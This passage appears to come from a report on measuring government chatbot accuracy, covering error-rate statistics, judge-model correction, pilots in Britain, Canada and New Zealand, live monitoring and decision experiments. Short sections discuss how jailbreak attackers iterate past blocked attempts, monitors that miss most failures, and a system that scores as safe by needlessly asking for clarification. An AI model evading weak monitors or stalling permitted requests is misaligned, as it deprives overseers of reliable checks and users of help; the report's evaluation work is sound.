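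The same question can also get different answers on different days. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but a few were clearly inconsistent. A team can reduce the effect of this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question four times cuts the margin of error by about 30%. No number of repeats could cut it by more than about 42%, because repeats don't add new questions to the sample.

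### What it means to find no failures

For the worst errors, an agency hopes to find none at all. A sample with no failures still allows for a failure rate above zero, and the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how far above. If a chatbot fails at random at a rate of *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean answers

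Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. The rule works for samples larger than about 30.

The Canadian Digital Service (2025) reported that expert reviewers found no harmful responses in a trial of AI Answers. They graded 800 answers in the first trial. If none of those was harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3 ÷ 800, or nearly 0.4%.

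To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers contain a severe error, an agency would need to grade about 30,000 answers and find no severe errors. At five minutes per answer, this would take 2,500 hours of expert time. If the graders found one severe error, the agency would need about 47,000 answers in total to support the same claim.

Graders can also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting its finding of no harm. If graders catch only half of all severe errors, the highest plausible rate of severe errors doubles, and the agency needs 60,000 clean answers to bring it back down. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge model monitoring an AI transaction agent in live use caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A report of no failures from such a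 model puts no limit on the true failure rate until people have graded some of the same conversations.

The rule also applies to subgroups. Drug safety specialists use it for age groups, for example, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An agency that found no severe errors in 3,000 answers could say that its severe error rate is probably below 0.1%. If only 60 of those answers concerned disability benefits, the limit for that topic would be 5%.

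#### A cheaper way to look for rare errors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) argues that reviewing samples of medical advice can't systematically find the rare, severe failures that matter most. Its test uses 100 real cases that doctors had referred to specialists, with 1,000 variants. Specialists rated in advance how much harm each possible recommendation or omission could do.

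An agency could also sample only the questions it considers most dangerous. Suppose that severe errors happen only on questions about tax on gifts, immigration deadlines and a few other topics, and that these make up 1% of what people ask. If 300 random questions from this group produce no severe error, the rate within the group is probably below 1%. The rate across all questions is then below 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. This takes 300 graded answers instead of 30,000, but the result depends on the agency's list of dangerous topics being complete. A smaller random sample of all other questions would help to check the list.

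#### Why the rule doesn't fit jailbreaks

If the 508 blocked jailbreak attempts in the GOV.UK Chat pilots had been random trials, the rule of three would put the highest plausible success rate at 3 ÷ 508, or about 0.6%.

Attackers can keep trying. At a 0.6% success rate per attempt, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

Jailbreak attempts aren't random trials, because attackers choose their wording, learn from each refusal and copy what has worked for others. A single person may have made dozens of the 508 attempts with small changes to one idea. After launch, someone may post a method online that none of the pilot users thought of, giving thousands of people a trick that works nearly every time. So the 0.6% isn't an upper limit on the risk after release. Red teaming by skilled testers doesn't provide a failure rate for the public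 either.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A judge model's mistakes can distort a score by much more than the margin of error. The table applies the correction from Lee and colleagues to two judges that both pass 90% of a chatbot's answers. The margins assume that each judge graded 1,338 answers and that experts graded another 200, chosen at random, to measure the judges' error rates.

| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
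|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers passed | 95% | 98% |
| Share of wrong answers passed | 30% | 50% |
| Observed pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| True accuracy after correction | 92% | 83% |
| Approximate margin after correction | 6 points | 8 points |
| Approximate margin from the 200 expert grades alone | 4 points | 5 points |

With the stricter judge, the calculation is (0.90 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or 92%. With the more lenient one, it is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (0.98 − 0.50), or 83%. The same reported score could therefore come from a chatbot that gives a substandard answer once in 13 times or once in six.

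The corrected margins are several times wider than 1.6 points because the experts' 200 grades give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. At 92% accuracy, only about 15 of the 200 answers would be wrong, and the agency would have to use those 15 to estimate how often the judge passes a wrong answer. The correction also divides by the difference between the judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers, so it becomes unstable when those rates are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns.

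In both examples, the agency would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using the 200 expert grades, but Lee and colleagues identify conditions in which a corrected judge does better than people alone. An agency can also combine the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* considers a method that starts with the experts' pass rate and adds a fraction of the judge's pass rate on the full test minus its pass rate on the experts' sample. Suppose experts pass 92% of their 200 answers, while the judge passes 91% of those and 90% of the full test. If the fraction is one half, the estimate is 92 + 0.5 × (90 − 91), or 91.5%. If the judge adds little information, the evaluator can set the fraction close to zero.

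A few hundred randomly chosen answers graded by experts may give a more useful accuracy figure for a release decision than thousands graded by a model.

### Errors at national scale

If a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a day and an estimated 90% of its answers are accurate, it gives about 10,000 inaccurate answers a day. Given the 1.6-point margin of error, the actual number could be 1,600 higher or lower.

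GOV.UK Chat might be close to that volume. People in the app pilot asked about one question a week each. If all 563,000 registered app users did the same, the chatbot would get about 84,000 questions a day. Actual use was probably much lower at first, because users had to opt in and pilot volunteers tend to be keen. But GDS also plans to test the chatbot across the GOV.UK website, which would bring in many more people.

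Many substandard answers do no harm, for instance because the user didn't need the part that was missing. Severe errors matter more, and a pilot can't rule out large numbers of them at this scale:

| Graded answers with no severe error | Highest plausible rate | Severe errors a day at 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 800 | 0.38% | 375 |
| 1,338 | 0.22% | 224 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

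These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be far lower or even zero. But even a chatbot that met the standard of 1 in 10,000 could give 10 people a day, or about 3,650 a year, an answer that seriously harms them. An agency should therefore plan for severe errors before launch, including how people can report them and who will correct them. A large total isn't in itself a reason to withhold the chatbot from the public, since helplines and search pages also mislead many people.

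### Weighting errors by severity

A chatbot that makes more errors can still do less harm if its errors are less serious. Suppose an agency tests two chatbots on 1,000 questions each, giving a needless refusal a weight of 1 and a wrong answer that costs the user money a weight of 5.

| | Weight | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | 1 | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that cost money | 5 | 10 | 40 |
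| Total errors | | 100 | 60 |
| Weighted total | | 140 | 220 |

Chatbot B is better by a simple count, handling 94% of questions well against 90% for chatbot A. With the agency's error weights, chatbot A is clearly better, but this ranking holds only if a costly wrong answer counts as more than about 2.3 refusals. Most people would probably accept that weighting for a surprise tax bill, but perhaps not for a mistake that costs someone £2.

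Real systems with similar error rates also differ in how bad their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the errors of 21 language models on a scale from 0 to 4. In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the two error rates were within five percentage points, but one model's errors were clearly more likely to be severe.

Weighted scores also have a weakness, because a system can avoid serious mistakes by rarely answering. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 32 automated systems on spoken service calls and weighted their errors from 1 for minor friction to 10 for a threat to life. The rankings by weighted risk and by accuracy differed considerably, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. One of the three safest systems by weighted risk was only 9% accurate, because it usually asked for clarification when it should have acted.

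Counting omissions as harm corrects for this. Wu and colleagues found that an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their medical cases. For the AI systems they tested, the range was 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. These medical figures won't carry over to benefits advice, but a person who never hears about a benefit can lose as much money as one who is told the wrong rate. A severity scale for a government chatbot should count both errors.

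An agency should set its accuracy target and the weight it gives each level of error severity before it sees the results. It should also publish the number of errors at each level, so that people who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

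## Pilots, staged release and monitoring

In a pilot, people ask the chatbot their own questions in their own words, which a prepared test can only imitate. More than 10,000 people tried GOV.UK Chat before Britain opened it to all users of its government app. The public had asked AI Answers, Canada's federal chatbot, nearly 8,000 questions by January 2026. Both governments report accuracy of 90% or more, but they define accuracy differently. They have published much less about how they would notice a decline after launch, or what would make them switch the chatbot off.

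### GOV.UK Chat's two pilots

The Government Digital Service recruited 10,136 people for a web pilot that began in 2024, and they asked 23,838 questions. In 2025 it gave 641 people a test version of the GOV.UK app that included the chatbot, and they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The app was distributed through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unreleased apps, so nobody in that pilot used an Android phone. The web pilot may also have been skewed towards small businesses, since ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* presents the government's trial as help for them.

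For the web pilot, GDS ran 99 remote usability tests of five timed tasks each, asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week, and analysed 576 survey responses. Its staff also scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, traced 4,764 user journeys and read 29 conversations closely. For the app pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, watched 12 people use the chatbot, and asked 144 people to judge answers that arrived at different speeds.

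Few agencies have described their research in this much detail, but GDS has published only some of the results. It says the chatbot saves people time, and bases this on what users told its researchers. The timed tasks could provide firmer evidence, but in its summary of the pilots GDS doesn't say how long the tasks took or how many people completed them, or compare the results with an ordinary search of GOV.UK.

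The accuracy score rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% on the latest. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models. It also switched supplier from OpenAI to Anthropic during that period, Civil Service World reports. GDS hasn't said whether both scores come from the same questions. If the later questions were easier, they account for part of the 14-point gain.

If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the 88% of in-scope questions that GOV.UK Chat answers, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) get an accurate answer. GDS doesn't publish this combined figure, which is closer to what a user wants to know before asking a question.

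Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS found that users would tolerate this wait but were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster answers. The newest models tend to be more accurate but slower, so GDS knowingly gave up some user satisfaction for more accuracy.

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS analysed only 45 responses, so the percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 59% to 84% for usefulness and 50% to 77% for satisfaction. The respondents were also only 7% of the pilot's users, and people who answer surveys may not be typical.

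In one of the earliest trials, a private pilot with around 1,000 users, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. The scores had hardly changed by the later survey, although the chatbot had probably become much more accurate. The two groups were different and the second was tiny, so the surveys could have missed a real change. But an agency that relied on satisfaction alone would have had little reason to think the later version was better.

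### What GDS has published since launch

The chatbot was live in the app for seven weeks before it was announced. In that time, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, or about 300 a day, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS). Those people made up roughly 1.4% of the app's registered users. GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot, but gave no figure, sample size or method.

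Later updates add little evidence. A July post, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026), says that "thousands" of people use the chatbot. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) described the design work and still called the chatbot experimental. It gives no new accuracy score, but it reports that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government. GDS took this as a reason not to overstate what the chatbot can do, since people who are impressed by a chatbot may check its answers less. The most specific published evidence about the live service came from outside government, in the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's test of its tax answers.

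### Canada's AI Answers

The Government of Canada ran three trials of AI Answers, which writes short replies based on federal websites and covers every federal department. In the trials, visitors to certain Canada.ca pages saw an invitation to try it.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
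| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Graded answers | 800, or 13% of questions | 994 | 1,155, of which an AI system graded 174 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | Not given |
| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The government's account gives two different shares for expert grading in the first trial. It says experts evaluated 800 questions, which would be 45% of the total, but later gives the share as 13%, or about 230 questions. The lower number fits the figure of 30% for all three trials, because 800 would raise that figure to 38%. The margin of error on the 94% figure is about 1.6 points with 800 graded answers and about 3.1 points with 230. With 230, a finding of no harmful answers would also be compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%.

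The team also changed the chatbot in the middle of the first trial. In June, 12% of questions were one or two words long, so in July the team blocked very short questions. It also cut the maximum length from 400 characters to 260 because it found that longer questions were often confusing or included attempts to manipulate the system, according to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025). Both changes keep difficult questions out of the sample, so the accuracy score can rise without any answer getting better. The lower limit also means that someone who needs 300 characters to explain a complicated family situation has to leave something out.

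The trials were more useful for finding faults than for measuring accuracy. Some people never answered the chatbot's clarifying questions, apparently because they hadn't scrolled far enough to see them. A test with scripted replies would have missed this. Answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain an error. Departments that graded answers also found mistakes in their own web pages, including outdated instructions for submitting forms to Service Canada. Those mistakes would have misled even people who never used the chatbot.

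In early testing, French answers were wrong more often than English ones, and the model tended to invent French web addresses by translating English addresses, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026). The team now has the model write each answer in English first and then translate it. In the third trial, accuracy was 96.9% in English and 96.1% in French.

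Positive feedback fell by 23 percentage points over the three trials while accuracy rose. The government says feedback "held at 65%" despite more complex topics, but it was 77% in the previous trial. Harder topics may well explain the fall, and so might answers that were correct but not very helpful. The most common complaint was that the link led to a general topic page instead of the page the person needed. The government doesn't say how many people left feedback, so some of the change could be chance.

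The claims about saved phone calls also come from this feedback. In the first trial, 22% of the people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office. In the second, 21% of those who had found the answer helpful said the same, which would be about 16% of everyone who gave feedback. These people did not have to provide evidence that they hadn't called later.

By July 2026 the team had run a fourth trial, according to FWD50's conference listing *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026). The listing puts the total at over 8,000 questions, so the fourth trial was presumably small, and it repeats the third trial's accuracy figure of 96.7%. The government expects to launch AI Answers by the end of March 2027.

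### Why Britain's 90% and Canada's 95% don't compare

An answer that covers only part of the question usually fails GDS's standard. Canada's accuracy figure is the share of answers without an error, including those that graders didn't consider fully correct and useful. These made up about 14 in every 100 in the second trial.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and complete, 15 are correct but incomplete, and 5 are wrong. Canada would report 95% accuracy, while GDS would report 80%.

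AI Answers might not do quite that badly by the British standard, because some of its answers may have missed the top grade over a vague link, which GDS might not treat as inaccurate. Based on the second trial's figures, it would probably score between 80.5% and 95% under that standard. GOV.UK Chat's 90% is inside that range, so we can't tell from the published results which chatbot is better.

The two services also aim for different kinds of answer. AI Answers tries to keep to four sentences and a single link, according to its product manager in the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026). It deliberately leaves details to the linked page, so a British grader might mark many of its answers incomplete. The questions differ too. In the second trial, 462 of the 2,866 questions were about AI Answers itself.

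A fair comparison would involve asking both systems the same questions and having the same people grade the answers. The Canadian team did something like this with ChatGPT, which scored about 56% on a standard set of Canada.ca questions. The team didn't say which version it tested or whether ChatGPT could search the web, and either could change the score a lot.

### New Zealand's smaller pilot

New Zealand tested an AI assistant that searched 21 government websites. The team interviewed 26 people online while they used it, and another 95 tried it remotely without a researcher present. The team also ran four rounds of automated tests with 104 questions from 15 agencies, according to the New Zealand Government. A recruitment firm found participants of different ages, ethnicities and levels of education, from cities and the countryside. The group was small, but probably more varied than a group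 of people who click on a banner.

In the pilot, 85% of participants said the assistant was more efficient than their previous ways of finding government information. The New Zealand Government reports that the assistant also invented links and gave wrong answers with too much confidence. It sometimes tried to work out whether people were eligible for a service, which other tools on agency websites already did. When the team tested the language models it was considering with violent or aggressive messages, some encouraged harmful actions.

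Rewriting the instructions improved performance by 77% to 115%. But the published accounts don't include an accuracy rate, so it is unclear how good the assistant was by the end.

### What pilots leave out

People choose whether to join a pilot, and in Canada few did. On the Canada.ca contact page, 2.0% of visitors clicked on a banner at the bottom of the screen. On the health pages, between 0.03% and 0.04% did, or about one visitor in 3,000. Visitors who didn't click may have been in more of a hurry, less comfortable with AI or content with the page they were on.

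The pilots' reliance on volunteers matters less for an opt-in service than for one that everyone encounters. The people who turned on GOV.UK Chat in the app were also volunteers, so the pilots may be a reasonable guide to its early users. They are a weaker guide to users of the GOV.UK website, where GDS planned to start testing the chatbot later in 2026. GDS is already working on ways to help people with little experience of AI ask a first question, which suggests that some of them find this hard.

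A pilot's timing can also skew its results. Most Canadians must file their tax returns by the end of April, and none of the three AI Answers trials ran in the months before that deadline. Tax questions made up 22% of the questions in the first trial and 14% in the second. They might be more common and harder in March.

Users also can't tell whether most of the answers they receive are correct. The pensioner who was told to keep a heating payment would probably have clicked "useful", while someone who correctly learned that they don't qualify for a benefit might have clicked the opposite. Satisfaction ratings can't replace a measure of accuracy, but they do show whether people could follow the answer and would come back, which an expert grader can't judge for them.

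The worst consequences may appear after the pilot ends. GDS's app pilot lasted four weeks, but a tax penalty can take a year or more to appear. To find such cases, an agency would have to contact some users months later and compare what they did with what the rules allowed. Neither Britain nor Canada has reported doing this.

### Releasing a chatbot in stages

A staged release exposes a few people to the chatbot's faults before everyone can use it. GOV.UK Chat went from a small internal group to about 1,000 users, then to the two public pilots, and then to the app. The seven weeks without publicity were another stage. If the chatbot had started giving dangerous answers, GDS could have withdrawn it from a few thousand people with little disruption. GDS describes the approach as "rolling out in stages and making improvements as we go", according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active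 role in government operations*.

The United States staged the release of America.gov by function. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the site opened to the whole public on its first day but could only provide information, with forms, applications and renewals due from 2027. Mary Bati, the top technology official at the White House's National Design Studio, which built the site, expected passport applications to begin going live sooner, in December 2026, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026). She stressed that the State Department would still decide each application.

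Limiting a chatbot's functions keeps early mistakes from changing anyone's records, but it doesn't limit how many people receive a wrong answer. An agency could limit both by giving each new function to a small group first. In the United States, the pilot exemption would allow this even for a high-impact function that doesn't yet meet every requirement.

Between stages, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to continue. GDS has explained why it felt confident enough to expand, but not what result would have made it wait.

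A chatbot labelled "beta" or "experimental" may still be open to everyone. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official user guide, calls the chatbot experimental even though anyone with the app can use it. The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation* reports that the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, has a chatbot in beta and tells people to "use this information at your own risk". The warning is honest, but someone with a tax bill may not have a better source.

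### Checking live answers

A tool can perform worse in daily use than in a pilot. The best British example is a tool for officials rather than a public chatbot. The Home Office, which runs the asylum system, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. In its pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the department removed them from the trial, so caseworkers presumably judged the tool by the remaining summaries.

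Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that spot checks found a higher error rate after the Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026 than the pilot had found. The group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, drew on ministers' replies and freedom of information responses. Its summary doesn't give the live error rate, and the checkers may have used a stricter standard. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tool will perform as well after release as it did in its pilot.

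The group also criticises the Home Office because its experts checked just 0.3% of summaries between April and July. For measuring accuracy, the number of checks matters more than the share checked. A random 0.3% of 100,000 chatbot answers is 300, enough for a rough estimate, but 0.3% of 10,000 is only 30.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) says it monitors GOV.UK Chat automatically and has people review the conversations that the software flags. Software can check every conversation, but reviewers who read only flagged ones will never see the errors it misses. If 1,000 answers are wrong and the software catches 200 of them, reviewers won't know about the other 800. They also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. GDS says its experts analyse conversation logs, but doesn't say how they select them or how many they read.

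A modest weekly sample would catch a large drop in accuracy. Suppose an agency grades 200 random answers every week and investigates whenever fewer than 172 are accurate:

| True accuracy | Chance of an alarm in any one week |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 3% |
| 85% | About 61% |
| 80% | About 98% |

If accuracy stayed at 90%, the agency would have one or two false alarms a year. If it fell to 85%, the agency would have about an 85% chance of noticing within two weeks. At five minutes an answer, the grading would take about 17 hours a week. A sample this small wouldn't detect a decline in one rare topic, so the agency would need extra checks on the topics where mistakes would be most serious.

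User feedback costs less and arrives faster. The Government of Canada's *Iterative design for AI help applications* suggests asking users whether each answer was good or needs improvement, then letting them say whether it was unclear, off the point, incomplete or incorrect. It also recommends inviting a random selection of chatbot users to a survey about whether they completed their task, so that the agency can compare them with people who used only the web pages. Random invitations reduce the risk of hearing only from very satisfied or very dissatisfied users, but they don't make the two groups alike, because people with harder problems may be more likely to use the chatbot.

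The same guidance says that success depends on how many users say the application solved their problem and on how accurate its answers are, not on how many people use it. Most figures GDS has published since launch are counts of users and questions. In the United States, Bati expects the greatest sign of America.gov's success to be "the hours that we're saving Americans at home". Hours saved would be a better measure than traffic if the agency also subtracted the hours people spend correcting wrong answers.

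### When the model or the web pages change

A pilot tests one version of a chatbot, and that version may soon be replaced. GDS built GOV.UK Chat so that it can move to new models as they come out, and regularly reviews its choice of model. A new model may be better on average but worse on one topic, or it may refuse questions that the old one answered.

A small fix for one topic can make the chatbot's answers on other topics worse. If engineers rewrite the instructions so that the chatbot always mentions other income in answers about the Winter Fuel Payment, it may begin adding irrelevant conditions to answers about passports. The Government Digital Service (GDS) avoids fixes aimed at particular questions because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and an improvement has to work across all of them. Engineers can use GDS's evaluation software to rerun their prepared tests after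 each change.

When the rules change, the test's reference answers need updating before the test is rerun. If a benefit rate rises in April and nobody updates the reference answer, the test will fail a chatbot that gives the new rate and pass one that gives the old rate. Someone has to link each test question to its source page and review the question whenever that page changes.

Canada announced its budget on 4 November 2025, during the second trial of AI Answers. Within an hour, the AI Answers team had added special instructions for budget questions, and it tested and adjusted the links as soon as the new pages went up. The government says every question from the public about the announcement got a clear and accurate answer. However, the team knew the date of the budget in advance, and it gets no such warning when a department edits an eligibility page without announcing the change.

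Officials may also change what a chatbot is allowed to discuss. The clearest case is America.gov, which switched overnight from answering a question about the 2020 election to declining it. The Straits Times reported that the White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated". Outside tests go out of date quickly when such changes are made. Gounder put her health questions to America.gov within a day of its launch, and the same questions might get different answers now. A public log with the date of each change to the model, the instructions and the permitted topics would let outsiders know when to test again.

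### Deciding when to switch it off

The Canada.ca Experience Office says a government chatbot needs evidence that its team has defined, measured and managed "accuracy thresholds". It doesn't publish the thresholds for AI Answers or say what happens if the chatbot falls below one. GDS describes how it monitors GOV.UK Chat but doesn't name an accuracy level or type of error that would lead it to withdraw the service. Either team may have set such limits internally.

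There are good reasons to set these limits before launch. Once people depend on a chatbot, withdrawing it has costs of its own, and a minister who has praised it in public won't want to announce its suspension. The agency also has milder options than closing the whole service, and it can match them to the problem:

| What the agency finds | What it could do |
|---|---|
| The weekly sample falls below the accuracy limit | Go back to the last version that passed, then look for the cause |
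| The chatbot wrongly assures someone that they owe no tax | Replace answers on that topic with a link and a phone number, and search the logs for similar cases |
| A working jailbreak spreads online | Tighten the guardrails, or pause the chatbot if that fails |
| A department changes the rules on a benefit | Retest that topic before the new rules take effect |
| Monitoring stops working | Limit the chatbot to search results until it is working again |

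GOV.UK Chat already sorts questions by type before answering, so GDS could probably block a single topic without much new engineering. It would have to rehearse this, because an untested block may not work when it is needed. Reaching people who have already had a wrong answer is harder. GDS keeps conversations for 12 months and could find others who asked the same thing, but it has published no plan for telling them about the error.

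## Experiments on what people do with the answers

A good answer helps only if the person reading it then does the right thing. In an Oxford-led study of 1,298 members of the public, language models on their own identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. An agency needs a randomised experiment that scores people's conclusions as well as the chatbot's replies to find out whether a government chatbot has a similar gap. No government appears to have published such an experiment on a live public chatbot. The closest trials used mock government web pages, caseworkers who help people claim food benefits, and officials who handle unemployment claims.

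### How to test decisions

An agency writes realistic cases and recruits people who resemble its users. It randomly assigns each person to the chatbot, the existing website or the helpline. Everyone works through the same cases and says what the person in each one should do. Random assignment should make the groups similar in education, patience and other traits, so a clear difference in their scores can be attributed to the service.

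The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that runs experiments on public policy, ran one such experiment with about 5,000 people in November 2023. In one case from BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), a landlord raises the rent by 35% three months into a one-year fixed tenancy. Participants had to say whether the landlord needed the tenant's agreement, when the increase could legally take effect and what the tenant should do next. Everyone saw a mock government page that contained the answers, and four of the five groups also had some version of a chatbot.

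People who were offered a chatbot did worse overall than people without one. About 40% of those offered a chatbot sent it a message, and they answered more accurately than those who ignored it.

Both results can be true because participants chose whether to use the chatbot. Suppose 40% of people are careful and would score 5 out of 6 unaided, while the rest are in a hurry and would score 3. The average without a chatbot is 3.8. Now suppose only the careful people use the chatbot, and it lowers their scores by 0.2. They average 4.8, above the 3.8 average without a chatbot, even though the chatbot lowered their scores. An agency should therefore compare everyone it assigned to the chatbot with everyone it assigned to the website, whether or not they used the chatbot.

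BIT also found that people with a chatbot were more likely to say the task wasn't challenging (64% to 69%, compared with 62% of people without one). They were more likely to want the government to use AI for such tasks, too (72% to 77%, compared with 63%). An agency that had only run a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the chatbot was working.

The trial is three years old, and chatbots have improved a lot since. Participants also had the answers on the page in front of them, so the chatbot had little to add. BIT expected larger benefits when people have to search the whole of GOV.UK. It recommended making experiments like this a core part of beta testing because they are cheap and quick. The Government Digital Service hasn't published how many users reached the right conclusion in its pilots.

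The number of participants matters here too. If about 70% of people reach the right conclusion on a case, a trial with 1,000 people in each group can measure the difference between two groups to within about 4 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large benefit or harm, but not a small one.

An agency can also run an experiment on real decisions. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* describes a field experiment with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, that could appeal against their property tax. All of them got a website with personalised information and filing instructions, and for a random half the website also included an AI chatbot. A government that releases its chatbot in stages could likewise choose the first users at random and later compare, say, how many people in each group had to correct a tax return.

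### The Oxford study

In the Oxford-led study, Bean and colleagues gave participants medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what kind of care to seek. There was a gap of at least 60 percentage points between the models alone and the people using them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as evidence that developers test medical chatbots on problems that someone has already clarified.

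Participants in the comparison group relied on whatever they would ordinarily use. The language models could nearly always name the condition, but people who had one did no better than this group at identifying conditions or choosing care, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer the public.

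We shouldn't expect a 60-point gap for every government service. Someone who wants to know the passport fee has nothing to explain and only one number to remember. The gap is likely to be larger when the answer depends on circumstances the user has to describe, as it does for most benefits and many tax questions.

Blanchard and colleagues take the study as a sign that failures can come from how people interact with the model, as well as from the model's errors. Separate research suggests that people may leave out facts the model needs or misunderstand a correct reply.

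*LexPilot* (2026) measured the first problem with 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students. Each read about a real civil case for two minutes and then, from memory, wrote a request for advice to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the key details experts had identified, and the others included 68.1%. Both groups wrote messages of similar length, so the students without legal training seem to have left details out because they didn't know which facts mattered. The study is tiny, but its result is consistent with the example of the pensioner who asks about a heating payment and doesn't mention any other income.

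*Non-Experts & Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) found that people misread American tax guidance written for non-experts. Some of their misconceptions were predictable, but others were not what legal experts might expect. A tax expert who grades a chatbot's answer as clear and complete may therefore be wrong about how a taxpayer will understand it.

### Whether newer models close the gap

Newer models might do better by asking for the missing facts. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four medical cases that began with a vague message. In one case, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection.

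In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illnesses or regular medication. When the researchers added an instruction to ask the most important questions first, the premature advice stopped in all 12 conversations, but only one of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about illness or medication. Evidently, it is easier to prompt a model to ask questions before giving advice than to prompt it to ask the right ones.

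These conversations followed scripts, so they don't show what real patients would have done. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, that has the same limitation. In that test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

A larger study of real users, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the two specially designed versions as more comprehensive than those with a basic chatbot, and users of those versions more often felt prepared. But as BIT's participants showed, feeling prepared isn't the same as making a better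 decision. None of these studies repeats the Oxford test, so we don't know whether current models would narrow the gap it found.

### Caseworkers and food benefits

The best evidence on benefits comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people claim food benefits but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question.

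The researchers prepared the chatbot's suggestions in advance, with correct and incorrect versions for the questions, which let them set its accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average. But caseworkers with a nearly perfect one still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, because they often rejected correct suggestions. Improving the chatbot from good to nearly perfect raised their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and that figure is uncertain because one of those groups had just 17 people.

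On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw an incorrect suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a suggestion and 73% with a correct one. Incorrect suggestions lowered accuracy by 18 points.

Incorrect suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to about 25%, while correct ones raised it to about 85%. On these figures, a chatbot would have to be right about 83% of the time just to avoid making caseworkers worse at easy questions. This is a rough estimate, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. A much less accurate chatbot would still help on hard questions, where correct suggestions raised accuracy from 22% to 68%. An agency therefore can't judge whether a chatbot is accurate enough without knowing how well people do on their own.

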